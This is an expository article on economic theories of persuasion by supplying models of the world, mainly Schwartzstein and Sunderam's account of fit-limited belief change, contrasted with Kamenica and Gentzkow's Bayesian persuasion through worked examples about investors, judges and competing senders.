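# Persuasion by supplying models of the world instead of information

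## What it means to persuade with a model

Model persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes by offering a new interpretation of facts they already have. American presidential candidates do this after the Iowa caucuses, traditionally the first contest for a party's nomination. Donors already know when a candidate has done badly there, but the candidate can tell them that "they pick corn in Iowa and presidents in New Hampshire", the next state to vote. Donors who accept this learn nothing new about the Iowa vote, but they stop treating it as a sign of how the campaign will end. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, give this example alongside estate agents who attribute a neighbourhood's high prices to its schools, and opposing lawyers who build their cases on the same evidence.

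The idea has roots in older research on narratives and on what psychologists and organisation theorists call sense-making, the search for an explanation that ties events together. Economists began to write formal theories of this kind of persuasion around 2018. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) describe these theories as a break with a tradition in which a claim could persuade listeners only if they believed the speaker knew more of the facts.

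### Beliefs, data and Bayes' rule

In these theories, a sender tries to change the beliefs of a receiver, who cares about some unknown fact called the state. For the donors, the state is whether the candidate can win the nomination. The data are what the receiver observes and the sender cannot alter, here the Iowa result. Any observation that could have occurred is called a signal. The receiver's probabilities for the possible states are called the prior before accounting for the data and the posterior afterwards.

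A likelihood is the probability of a signal if a given state is the true one. A model is a complete set of likelihoods, one for every signal in every state. A donor whose model makes a bad night in Iowa rare among eventual winners will be much less confident after one that the candidate will win. The candidate's slogan amounts to a different model, in which eventual winners and losers are equally likely to have such a night, so the result gives the donor no reason to change their estimate of the candidate's chances.

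Bayes' rule turns a prior, a model and a signal into a posterior:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) ÷ P(signal)

The last term is the overall probability of the signal, which is the sum over all states of the prior times the likelihood.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam work the rule through with an investor called Pat, whom a broker wants to interest in an actively managed fund. The fund is either good, meaning that it will do better than a passive index fund, or bad. Pat's prior that it is good is 20%, and he will invest only if his belief reaches 50%. He then learns that the fund had high returns last year. In Pat's model a good fund has a high year with probability 75% and a bad fund with probability 25%, so:

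P(good | high) = (0.75 × 0.20) ÷ (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.15 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.43

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 funds like this one. Of the 20 good funds, 15 had a year of high returns, as did 20 of the 80 bad ones. So 15 of the 35 funds with high returns are good, or 43%. Pat's belief that the fund is good has more than doubled, but it is still below his threshold, so he keeps his money. He reached this belief with his default model, the one he uses if nobody offers him another.

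### Persuading with information

Economists had mostly studied how a sender can influence a receiver whose model stays fixed. The sender does this by choosing what data the receiver gets, which is information persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts when her probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 30%. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must report the full results.

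The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty if an investigation fully reveals guilt or innocence. The prosecutor can win more convictions with a deliberately imperfect investigation that produces one of two signals, guilty or innocent. The guilty signal always appears when the defendant is guilty, but it also appears with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent.

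Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The investigation produces the guilty signal for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half the defendants with that signal are guilty, so the judge's posterior is exactly 50% and she convicts. For the other 40 defendants, the investigation produces the innocent signal, her posterior falls to 0, and she acquits. She convicts 60 people in all, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. No other design yields more convictions, because the judge convicts only if her posterior is at least 50%, so the innocent people she convicts can't outnumber the 30 guilty ones.

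The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision jumps at a threshold. She would acquit at 30% anyway, so he loses nothing when her belief drops to 0 in some cases, and those drops allow him to raise it to 50% in the others. He also depends on being unable to hide a bad result, since a judge who suspected him of hiding one would read his reports differently. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for prosecutors by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court decision that requires them to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused.

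The judge's posterior is 50% with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so its average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0 = 30%, which is her prior. For every Bayesian receiver with a fixed model, the expected posterior equals the prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for a state times the probability of the signal that led to it equals the state's prior times the likelihood of that signal in that state. The likelihoods within one state sum to 1, so summing over all signals leaves only the prior. Intuitively, if the judge expected the investigation to leave her more convinced of guilt on average, she would have grounds to be more convinced already.

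Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that the sender can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior (they call it "Bayes plausible") by choosing a suitable investigation. The averaging rule is therefore the only limit that the receiver's rationality places on the sender.

The rule holds when the signal probabilities are calculated from the receiver's own prior and model. Other people may expect her belief to shift on average. A prosecutor who was privately certain of guilt would be sure of the guilty signal, and would expect the judge's belief to rise from 30% to 50%. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between people who start with different priors. A wrong model has a similar effect. Pat expects 35% of funds to have a high year. If half of them do, his average posterior over many funds will be about 25%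 instead of 20%, even though he applies Bayes' rule correctly each time.

### Persuading with a model

In model persuasion, the data stay fixed and the sender chooses the model that the receiver applies to them. Lawyers persuade with information when they decide which evidence to gather and present. In closing arguments they turn to models, and each side offers the jury a way to interpret the evidence it has already heard. Schwartzstein and Sunderam draw this contrast between their theory and Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

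Pat's fund shows how much the choice of model can matter. Suppose a sceptical friend tells him that one year's returns are pure luck, as likely to be high for a bad fund as for a good one. Now suppose the broker tells him instead that a good fund always has a high year, while a bad one has one only a quarter of the time. In both cases, Pat's prior that the fund is good is 20%.

| Model | High year if fund is good | High year if fund is bad | Belief that fund is good after a high year | Belief that fund is good after a low year |
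|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's default | 75% | 25% | 43% | 8% |
| The friend's | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The broker's | 100% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

After a high year, Pat goes back to his original view of the fund if he uses the friend's model, but thinks well enough of it to invest if he uses the broker's. Nobody has told him anything more about the fund.

The broker's model works like the prosecutor's investigation. A good fund never fails the test, a bad one sometimes passes it, and a pass puts the receiver's belief at exactly 50%. But the prosecutor had to build a test with those properties and accept that it would clear the defendant in 40 cases out of 100. The broker only claims that last year's returns are such a test. She already knows the returns were high when she makes the claim, so she doesn't risk a low year, which would have taken Pat's belief to zero.

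The averaging rule still holds within each row of the table. Under the broker's model, a high year has probability 40%, and 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0 equals the prior of 20%. But the rule does not limit a sender who picks the row after seeing the data. If the returns had been low, the broker could have used the friend's model and told Pat to ignore them. If Pat accepts whichever model she offers, his belief ends at 50% or 20%, never below the prior. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, shows that a receiver who switches models between signals can have posteriors that are all above the prior.

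The broker cannot just assert that more than 20% of funds are good, because the prior represents knowledge of Pat's that she can change only by referring to the data. Pat also compares her model with his default, and how well a model explains the data limits how far it can shift his beliefs.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can judge a model once they hear it but do not come up with new ones themselves. They compare receivers to an audience that can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write one. Receivers have no prior over models. They also make no allowance for the sender's interests, or for her freedom to choose a model after seeing the facts, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge understands the prosecutor's motives perfectly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend this strong assumption with evidence that people react too little to their advisers' incentives,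 and they report that their main results hold in versions with a more sceptical receiver.

In the older theories, the receiver is certain that his model is right. A remark such as "one year's returns are just luck" can change his beliefs only if it reveals something the speaker knows. The same is true of a simulated person whose prior and likelihoods a programmer has fixed in advance.

In model persuasion, a receiver reads the data differently because somebody proposed a different reading. Disagreement over the same data is not enough to show that this has happened. *Change my view* (2026) points out that two rational Bayesians can update on identical evidence and move further apart because they hold different background beliefs, such as about the reliability of the source.

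Real senders often supply some of the evidence as well as a model for interpreting it. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) use the example of education and wages. Nobody disputes that the two are correlated, but schooling could raise earnings, high-earning careers could lead people to study more, or underlying ability could drive both. The sender in their theory proposes one of these explanations and chooses which additional variables to show the receiver.

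### Adding a hypothesis

Pat always knew that the fund was either good or bad, and the broker changed only what the returns implied about each possibility. A sender can also bring up a possibility that the receiver had not considered. Bayes' rule can't account for this change because it multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a state with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero however strong the evidence.

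Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, reworks the courtroom example to show the difficulty. A lawyer seeks compensation for a client. The judge thinks the damage is either $0, with probability 0.7, or $2, with probability 0.3 (the units could be thousands or millions). The lawyer considers $0, $1, $2 and $3 possible, with probabilities 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1. Suppose an investigation now proves damage of $3. That evidence had probability zero in both states the judge considered possible, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. He needs a new prior, which the rule does not supply. In Galperti's account, the judge first looks for a prior that gives the evidence positive probability, then updates it by Bayes' rule.

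Galperti's lawyer presents new evidence, unlike the broker, but in other cases a sender may only mention the possibility. Either way, the receiver's worldview changes, meaning the set of states he considers possible and the probabilities he gives them. *Persuasion* (Galperti 2019), the published version of the work, notes that people are often reluctant to make such a change and that the standard Bayesian framework cannot capture it. A change of worldview also alters the prior, which a new model need not do. Pat can adopt the broker's reading of the returns and still believe that 20% of funds are good, but a judge who admits a third level of damage has to take its probability from the two he already had.

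## How well a model fits limits how far it can move belief

The broker cannot talk Pat into just any reading of the fund's returns, because Pat checks each reading against what he already knows. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (*American Economic Review*, 2021) derive the exact limit this check puts on the beliefs a sender can produce. The limit is strict when the receiver already has a good explanation for the data and almost disappears when he doesn't.

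### How the receiver chooses

In the theory, the sender and receiver first see the same data. The sender then proposes a model, which she can tailor to the data. The receiver compares it with his default model and adopts whichever makes the data more probable, choosing hers if they tie. He then updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, using only the model he adopted, and takes the action that looks best to him.

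The quantity he compares is the fit of each model, meaning the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over the states by his prior:

fit = sum over all states of P(data | state) × P(state)

A model's fit is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Statisticians call the ratio of two models' fits a Bayes factor and use it to compare hypotheses. A receiver would also choose the best-fitting model if he gave equal weight to every model he had heard, updated those weights by Bayes' rule, and kept only the one with the most weight.

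Pat's default model has a fit of 35%, because he expects that share of funds to have a high year. The broker's model has to fit at least as well. The table compares several models once Pat has seen high returns.

| Model | High year if fund is good | High year if fund is bad | Fit | Belief that fund is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's default | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| High returns prove the fund is good | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
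| The broker's best model | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
| The broker's more cautious model | 100% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Returns are pure luck | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Every fund has a high year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The broker would most like Pat to believe that high returns prove the fund is good. But if only good funds had high years, just 20 funds in 100 would have one, while Pat's default model predicts 35. Her model fits the high returns less well than his default does, so he rejects it and keeps his own.

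She does better by admitting that some bad funds have high years too. Her model must predict high years for at least 35 of every 100 funds. The good funds can account for only 20 of these, so 15 of the 80 bad funds (18.75%) must also have high years. Then 20 of the 35 funds with high returns are good, so Pat's belief that the fund is good rises to 57%, the highest that any model he would accept can take it, and he invests.

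### The trade-off between fit and movement

Models that fit better tend to leave Pat closer to his prior of 20%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this. They define movement as the largest ratio, over all states, of posterior to prior probability. It equals 1 if the receiver's beliefs have not changed, and it grows as he becomes convinced of something he had thought unlikely. Their first lemma is that, among all models that lead to a given posterior, the best-fitting one has a fit of 1 divided by movement.

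The proof takes a few lines. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives:

P(data | state) = fit × (posterior ÷ prior)

The left side is a probability, so fit times the ratio of posterior to prior can't exceed 1 in any state. The largest value of that ratio across states is the movement, so fit is at most 1 ÷ movement.

One model that reaches this bound sets the likelihood of the data in each state to that state's ratio of posterior to prior, divided by the movement. No ratio is larger than the movement, so no likelihood exceeds 1. The model's fit is the average of these likelihoods, weighted by the prior. The weights cancel the priors in the ratios, and the posteriors sum to 1, so the fit is 1 divided by the movement, as required. Bayes' rule then gives the required posterior.

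The intuition is that people learn little from events they expected. If a model implies that the data were inevitable, it fits perfectly, but the receiver learns nothing from the data. A model under which the data reveal something remarkable must imply that they were unlikely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody could convince an audience that this shows he is the next LeBron James. It would show that only if no lesser player could make a free throw, and players that good are so rare that spectators would then hardly ever see one made.

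For Pat to invest, his belief that the fund is good must rise from 20% to 50%. That is a movement by a factor of 2.5, so no model that raises it that far can have a fit above 40%. The broker's more cautious model has a fit of exactly 40%.

Movement is measured as a ratio, so pushing a belief up from a low starting point is much harder than pushing it down. Suppose a rival of the broker wants Pat to be certain that the fund is bad. Pat's belief that it is bad only has to rise from 80% to 100%, a movement of 1.25, so the rival's model can have a fit of up to 80%. The rival can reach that limit by telling him that bad funds always have a high year and good funds never do. Pat accepts this perverse claim because it makes high returns more than twice as probable as his default model does.

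A real investor would probably refuse to consider such a model. The theory allows for this by giving each receiver a set of models he is willing to entertain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call a receiver "maximally open to persuasion" if he will entertain every possible model. They accept that nobody is like this, but use the case to find out how much comparing fits alone protects a receiver.

### Which beliefs a sender can reach

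The lemma leads directly to their Proposition 1. A receiver adopts the sender's model only if it fits at least as well as his default. Some model leading to a given posterior can meet this condition exactly when 1 ÷ movement is at least the default's fit. Since movement is the largest ratio of posterior to prior, every state must satisfy:

posterior ≤ prior ÷ fit of the default model

If the receiver is maximally open, the sender can produce all and only the posteriors that satisfy this inequality in every state. Pat's belief that the fund is good can be at most 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or 57%, as in the table.

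The ceiling would be much lower if Pat's prior were 10%. His default model would then have a fit of 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 30%, and the ceiling would be 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. Pat won't invest unless his belief reaches 50%, so the broker couldn't persuade him. Any model that raised his belief that far would make last year's returns less likely than his default model does.

A default model that fits poorly lets the sender move belief further, even when it leads to the same belief as one that fits well. Suppose returns can be low, high or very high, and that in Pat's default model 15% of good funds and 5% of bad funds have a very high year. Very high returns are then three times as likely for a good fund, just as high returns were, so they take his belief that the fund is good to the same 43%. But his default model gives them a probability of only 7%. The broker can tell him that good funds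 always have a very high year and bad funds never do. This model has a fit of 20%, compared with 7% for the default, so Pat adopts it and becomes certain that the fund is good.

Pat would be no safer if he knew from industry statistics that exactly 35% of funds have a high year. He would then reject any model that implied a different figure, but the broker's best model also implies 35%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove in their *Online Appendix* that, with a single sender, knowing how often each signal occurs never lowers the ceiling, because the sender can always reach it with a model that fits exactly as well as the default. To be safer, Pat would need to know something about how returns relate to quality.

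The ceiling also differs from one receiver to another, which makes it harder to persuade people in public. Schwartzstein and Sunderam add a second investor, Oscar, who has a prior of 40% and thinks that good and bad funds alike have a high year 64% of the time. The broker could persuade either man in private. But Oscar will accept only a model with a fit of at least 64% under his prior, so she has to concede that at least 40% of bad funds have high years. Pat accepts this model too, but it raises his belief that the fund is good only to 38%, which is too low for him to invest. If Pat had started at 25%, he would have invested without any persuasion, but overhearing the pitch to Oscar would have changed his mind.

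### An entrepreneur with a mixed record

An investor is considering an entrepreneur's sixth start-up. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The state is the probability that the new company will succeed, and the investor's prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. By default, she assumes that all the entrepreneur's companies have the same probability of success. Schwartzstein and Sunderam stipulate that this assumption is true.

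With this prior, the expected success probability after a run of companies is (successes + 1) ÷ (companies + 2). Three successes in five companies give 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. A sender who wants her to invest can say that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Three successes in three give 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

The false model also fits much better. Under the true model, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is the average of (1 − θ)² × θ³ over all values of the success probability θ, which is 1/60, or 1.7%. Under the sender's model, the entrepreneur had one success probability for the failures and drew a new one for the successes. The average of (1 − θ)² is 1/3 and the average of θ³ is 1/4, so the probability of the record is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. The investor adopts the false model because it makes the record five times as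 probable.

A sender cannot always improve a model's fit by adding parameters. If the record were just two failures, a model with a single success probability would have a fit of 1/3, while one that draws a new probability for each company would have a fit of only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Splitting the record raises the fit only when the two halves look different, which often happens by chance.

The sender can raise the investor's estimate further if the investor is willing to consider any model. The true model has a fit of 1/60, so by Proposition 1 no range of success probabilities can become more than 60 times as likely as it was before. The sender therefore raises the estimate most by moving all of the investor's belief into the top sixtieth of the range, from 98.3% to 100%. The investor's estimate is then the midpoint, a little over 99%. Under the model that achieves this, entrepreneurs in the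 top sixtieth always produce exactly this record and nobody else ever does.

The same method gives the highest estimate the sender can produce for any record. If the true model has a fit of f, the sender can move the investor's belief into the top fraction f of the range, and her estimate becomes 1 − f/2.

| Record | Fit of the true model | Estimate under the true model | Highest estimate the sender can reach |
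|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Two successes | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Two failures | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| One failure, then one success | 17% | 50% | 92% |
| Two failures, then three successes | 1.7% | 57% | 99% |

A sender can move belief as far with a record of two failures as with two successes, because the true model makes both records equally probable and the limit depends only on that probability. The sender only has to explain the failures as something the best entrepreneurs go through. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that founders and venture capitalists often argue this way, crediting later success to the lessons of an early failure.

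### When the true model loses

The investor in the entrepreneur example started with the true model and gave it up. Schwartzstein and Sunderam use this case to represent a receiver who has heard the truth, perhaps from an academic or a consumer watchdog. The receiver's belief in each state can then rise no higher than that state's prior divided by the fit of the true model, so knowing the true model protects the receiver well only if that model makes the data probable.

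Nobody could persuade drivers that a red light means go, because the usual explanation accounts for nearly everything they see at junctions. People are easier to persuade about stock prices. If prices move at random, the true model gives a low probability to any particular sequence of rises and falls. A sender who has already seen the sequence can propose a false model that gives it a much higher probability and so fits the data better than the true one.

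The true model also fits badly when events contradict what the receiver believed beforehand. A voter who thought a candidate competent will be more receptive to the claim that a bad gaffe meant nothing than a voter who expected gaffes. An unusually cold month surprises someone who accepts that the climate is warming, which makes them more open to a sender's claim that warming has paused.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the theory to technical analysis, the practice of predicting share prices from patterns in past prices. Their example is a broker's chart of Amazon's share price in January 2019, which marks a "support" level, where buyers supposedly step in, and a "resistance" level, where sellers do. In their version of the broker's model, the price has a 75% chance of rising on a given day if it last touched the support and 25% if it last touched the resistance. The observed prices are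 more than four times as probable under this model as under a random walk, in which each day's move is a coin toss. The analyst drew the two lines after seeing where the price had turned, which helped the model fit.

They also examine *Good to Great*, a bestselling management book from 2001. Its author, Jim Collins, picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. The returns in his sample are about eight times as probable under a model in which the companies' expected returns changed at their supposed leap as under a model in which nothing changed. Nearly 20 years later, the companies had gone back to being average, though the book was still selling well. With the returns from those years included, the leap model becomes about a quarter less probable than the no-change model.

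These calculations show that the popular stories pass the theory's test, given the default models that Schwartzstein and Sunderam chose for comparison. The calculations do not show that investors or managers believed the stories for this reason. The two claim to explain only why such models are compelling, not which of them will catch on.

Regulators often require a warning that past performance does not predict future results. If the theory is right, this warning protects investors less than it seems to. It gives them the true model, but they may still prefer a story that fits past performance better.

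Persuasion can leave the receiver better off. A patient who cannot interpret her test results may be better off with a doctor's interpretation, even a slanted one, than with none. But a receiver whose default model is already correct can lose but not gain on average, since any model that replaces it is wrong or redundant.

### Why more data can help the sender

In information persuasion, extra data from other sources generally leave the sender less room to sway the receiver. In model persuasion, the effect of a longer record depends on whether the receiver is open to different readings of the data.

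Pat's fund shows why. Suppose it had a high year and then a low one, and that in his default model the two years are independent once he knows the fund's quality. The probability of this record is 0.75 × 0.25 for a good fund and 0.25 × 0.75 for a bad one, or 18.75% in both cases, so his belief stays at 20%. But the ceiling is now 0.20 ÷ 0.1875, which is more than 1, so it no longer limits what the broker can make him believe. She can tell him that good funds always have a high year and then a low one, and that bad funds never do. Her model has a fit of 20%, higher than the default's 18.75%, and Pat becomes certain that the fund is good. The low year has helped her, because after the high year alone she could raise his belief only to 57%.

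Suppose Pat also learns something he can interpret in only one way, such as a regulator's finding about the fund's management, and it lowers his belief that the fund is good from 20% to 5%. The 5% replaces his prior, and the ceiling becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.1875, or 27%, which is too low for the broker to persuade him.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's Proposition 2 generalizes this contrast. They call data unambiguous if the receiver will accept only the true interpretation, and ambiguous if he will accept any. When he has both kinds, the probability the sender can get him to assign to a state can be no higher than its probability after the unambiguous data, divided by the default model's fit to the ambiguous data. As ambiguous data accumulate, the default model gives any particular record a lower probability, so the denominator shrinks towards zero. Eventually the sender can produce any belief that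 the unambiguous data have not ruled out. If unambiguous data accumulate instead, the numerator shrinks towards zero for every false state, and a fixed amount of ambiguous data cannot offset this.

Their example is an American presidential candidate. A long career in public life gives supporters and opponents plenty to interpret. But if a candidate is 29, nobody can argue that they are eligible, because the Constitution sets a minimum age of 35.

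The proposition assumes that receivers will accept any reading of the ambiguous data. To test the result without this assumption, Schwartzstein and Sunderam simulated coin flips from which a receiver estimates the chance of heads. The sender could only claim that flips before some point were irrelevant, and the receiver also had the true model. With 100 flips, having the true model protected the receiver from claims based on very short lucky streaks. This helped most when heads were rare and little when the coin was close to fair. Longer records increased the average overestimate because the sender had more starting points to choose from.

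The sender loses this benefit if the number of available stories does not grow with the data. A sender who may discard only the first one, two or three flips has almost no influence over a long record. The authors consider that restriction less realistic, but it suggests that a receiver can protect himself by deciding in advance which parts of a record he will let anyone discard.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a sender who can also gather evidence and has no wish to gamble, and a receiver who knows the true model but will consider any other. In their theory, the sender's best plan is to produce as much ambiguous and uninformative data as possible and no unambiguous data. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, by contrast, needs an investigation that gives the judge some information.

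### What the theory assumes

Several of these results depend on the receiver's naivety about models and the people who offer them. If he could think of models himself, he could answer the broker's story with a better-fitting one. And without a prior over models, he has no grounds for preferring a sensible story to a far-fetched one that fits slightly better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention a possible extension in which receivers give less weight to implausible or complicated models after hearing them, but they leave it out of the main theory.

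The receiver does not allow for the sender's freedom to choose a model after seeing the data. This failure causes much of the harm in the stock market examples, because someone who is free to search can find a pattern in almost any price history. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that trained researchers struggle with the same problem. Experimental economists only recently began to register their hypotheses publicly before running their studies. Aina studies a sender without this freedom, who must supply one or more models before knowing which signal the receiver will see.

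The limit on persuasion assumes that the sender cannot change the receiver's prior directly. Without this assumption, the broker could tell Pat that 90% of funds are good and that every fund was certain to have a high year. This story fits the data perfectly and leaves Pat believing there is a 90% chance that the fund is good. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that a sender who can propose a prior along with a model can produce any belief in a receiver who is open to every such proposal.

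They think people usually have priors of their own, but they allow for exceptions when someone has not thought enough about a question, as may happen in some laboratory experiments. These exceptions are serious because, in the theory, people are best protected on familiar subjects, where they know roughly how common good funds or guilty defendants are. On a new subject, the receiver may have no such knowledge to check the sender's account against.

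The basic theory also covers only one exchange. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a sender who speaks twice, with new data arriving in between. If the receiver is maximally open and acts only at the end, requiring the sender's second model to be consistent with her first does not restrict her. She can avoid committing herself at first by saying that the early results were inevitable and that it is too soon to learn anything from them.

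Speaking early can even help the sender. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 40% chance that a coin always lands heads and a 60% chance that it always lands tails. The coin then lands tails twice. By default the audience assumes that the same coin is used throughout, but it is open to other explanations. A sender who waits until after both flips can raise its belief that the next flip will be heads to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%. A sender who speaks after the first flip can already raise it to 67%. If the audience keeps this belief as its new prior, its default model gives the second tails a probability of only 33%. The ceiling is then 0.67 ÷ 0.33, which is above 1, so the sender can make the audience certain of heads even though it has seen only tails. In other examples, the sender does worse when her first model changes the prior.

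### Sceptical receivers

A more careful receiver might require a better fit from a model that suits the sender. Schwartzstein and Sunderam represent this by reducing the fit of any such model by a fixed percentage before comparing it with the default. This lowers the ceiling on the receiver's belief in each state by the same percentage.

Discounting the fit of a sender's model protects people least where the sender has the most room to move their beliefs. A small discount is enough to protect Pat. At 12.5%, his ceiling falls from 57% to exactly 50%, and with any larger discount the broker cannot get him to invest. The investor in the entrepreneur example is much harder to protect because her default fits so badly. If she halves the fit of the sender's model, the sender has to settle for the top thirtieth of the range instead of the top sixtieth, and her estimate falls from just over 99% to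 just over 98%. Even with a discount of 90%, it would still reach 92%.

Scepticism can also do harm, since a sender's interest sometimes coincides with the truth. A very sceptical receiver will accept a self-serving model only if it leaves him close to his prior belief. He therefore rejects accurate models that should change his mind, and senders respond by giving him reasons to ignore the data.

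### Receivers who average models

A receiver might also keep both models in mind and weight each by its fit, instead of choosing between them. With two states, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that the ceiling on a state becomes:

(prior + default fit × default posterior) ÷ (prior + default fit)

For Pat this is (0.20 + 0.35 × 0.43) ÷ (0.20 + 0.35), or 64%, which is higher than the 57% he could reach by choosing one model. The broker achieves this by claiming that high returns prove the fund is good. Pat rejected that model when he had to choose one, because its fit was only 20%. When he averages, it gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.55, or 36%. Under that model he is certain the fund is good, so this weight is enough to raise his belief well above the 43% he would hold under the other model alone.

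Averaging models protects Pat better than choosing one when his default explains the data badly. After very high returns, he could become certain that the fund was good if he chose one model. If he averaged them, his belief could rise only to 85%, because his default keeps some weight however badly it fits. If his default explained the data perfectly, choosing would keep his belief at his prior of 20%, while averaging could let it rise to 33%.

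## What happens when several models are on offer

Pat has so far compared his own model with one other. Investors and voters usually hear several models, either because rival senders disagree or because one sender offers more than one. Rival senders tend to cancel out the effect of the data on the receiver's beliefs. A single sender with conflicting models can push those beliefs in the same direction whatever the data turn out to be.

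### Rival senders

Suppose the broker earns more the more confident Pat is in the fund, while a competitor gains when his confidence falls. Both know that the fund had a high year, and Pat will consider any model. We can imagine them taking turns. The broker starts with her best model, which has a fit of 35% and raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57%. The competitor replies with the perverse model that all bad funds and no good ones have high years. This model has a fit of 80%, so Pat adopts it and becomes certain that the fund is bad. To win him back, the broker needs a model with a fit above 80%, but no model that fits so well can raise his belief that the fund is good above 25%.

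Each of them has to give ground to beat the other's fit:

| Fit the model must reach | Highest belief the broker can produce | Lowest belief the competitor can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 57% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
| 95% | 21% | 16% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

The contest ends when one of them tells Pat that every fund has a high year. No model can fit the returns better than this one, which leaves his belief at 20%, where it was before he saw them.

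Schwartzstein and Sunderam have the senders speak at the same time and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of proposals that no sender could improve on by changing only her own. The receiver adopts the best-fitting model he hears, or keeps his default if that fits best. Write Fit(μ) for the highest fit of any model that leads to the posterior μ, which is 1 divided by the movement. Their Proposition 3 covers two or more senders and a receiver who is maximally open to persuasion. He can hold the posterior μ in equilibrium exactly when Fit(μ) is at least the fit of his default and, for every sender and every other posterior μ′:

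if the sender prefers μ′ to μ, then Fit(μ′) ≤ Fit(μ)

If this condition failed, some sender could propose the best-fitting model for a posterior she preferred, and the receiver would adopt it. If it holds and all the senders propose the best-fitting model that leads to μ, no sender can gain by proposing a different one, because the others still propose the original model and no model that leads to a posterior she prefers fits better.

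The condition favours a sender who wants to leave the receiver close to his prior. If one sender always gains when the receiver's estimate of the state rises and another always gains when it falls, the prior is the only equilibrium belief. In Pat's case, the competitor has a reason to propose a perfectly fitting model whenever the belief is above 20%, and the broker does whenever it is below. The investor considering an entrepreneur's sixth start-up would likewise return to her prior estimate of 50% if she heard from both an optimist and a pessimist, having learned nothing from the two failures and three successes. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a tendency to "neutralize the data".

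Senders who all want the same thing do better. If two brokers both wanted Pat to think highly of the fund, any belief from 20% to 57% could be an equilibrium. Pat could still end up at the prior, because neither broker alone could beat a model that fits perfectly, but that may not be the most natural outcome.

In the theory, people who hear from one side overreact to the data, and people who hear from both sides underreact. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this difference could help explain why short conversations can change people's minds (Broockman and Kalla 2016; Pons 2018), yet views on political subjects such as climate change hardly respond to facts, even though many people are trying to shift them. There are many other possible explanations.

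### Why competition need not bring out the truth

Suppose Pat's default model is correct, so after a high year he should believe the fund is good with probability 43%. The broker alone moves him to 57%, 14 points too high. When the competitor joins in, he ends at his prior of 20%, 23 points too low, so hearing both leaves him further from the correct belief than hearing only the broker. With two brokers and no competitor, 43% is a possible equilibrium belief, but adding the competitor rules it out. Once the prior is the only equilibrium belief, adding more senders cannot change it, even if one of them wants Pat to hold the correct belief.

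Competition works better when senders supply information. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gets 60 convictions with an investigation that leaves the judge exactly 50% sure that each of the 60 is guilty. If the defence can order a further test of these people, it can pick one that proves the guilt of a single defendant and reveals nothing else. The judge convicts that defendant. Only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, so she now puts each one's probability of guilt at 49% and acquits them all. The defence can undermine any guilty signal in this way unless the signal proves guilt. A prosecutor who expects such a reply does best to order an investigation that fully reveals guilt or innocence.

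*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which two competing senders, who revealed information publicly and in turn, revealed more in total than a single sender did.

The judge can combine two tests, so each one adds to what she knows, but Pat has to choose between two models, and he picks the one that makes the returns less surprising. Schwartzstein and Sunderam see the result in stock market commentary. They quote a 1986 *Wall Street Journal* column in which Vermont Royster remarked that somebody always has an explanation ready for whatever the market did the day before. Such explanations fit the past very well but give almost no guidance about the future.

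The pressure to fit the data also affects a sender who wants Pat to hold the correct belief. After a high year, his belief depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Under the true model, high years are three times as common among good funds (75%) as among bad ones (25%). If an honest adviser reports those figures, her model has a fit of 35%, and the broker can still raise Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57%. If she instead tells him that good funds always have a high year and a third of bad ones do, the ratio is still three to one and his belief is still 43%, but the fit rises to 47% and the broker can no longer raise his belief.

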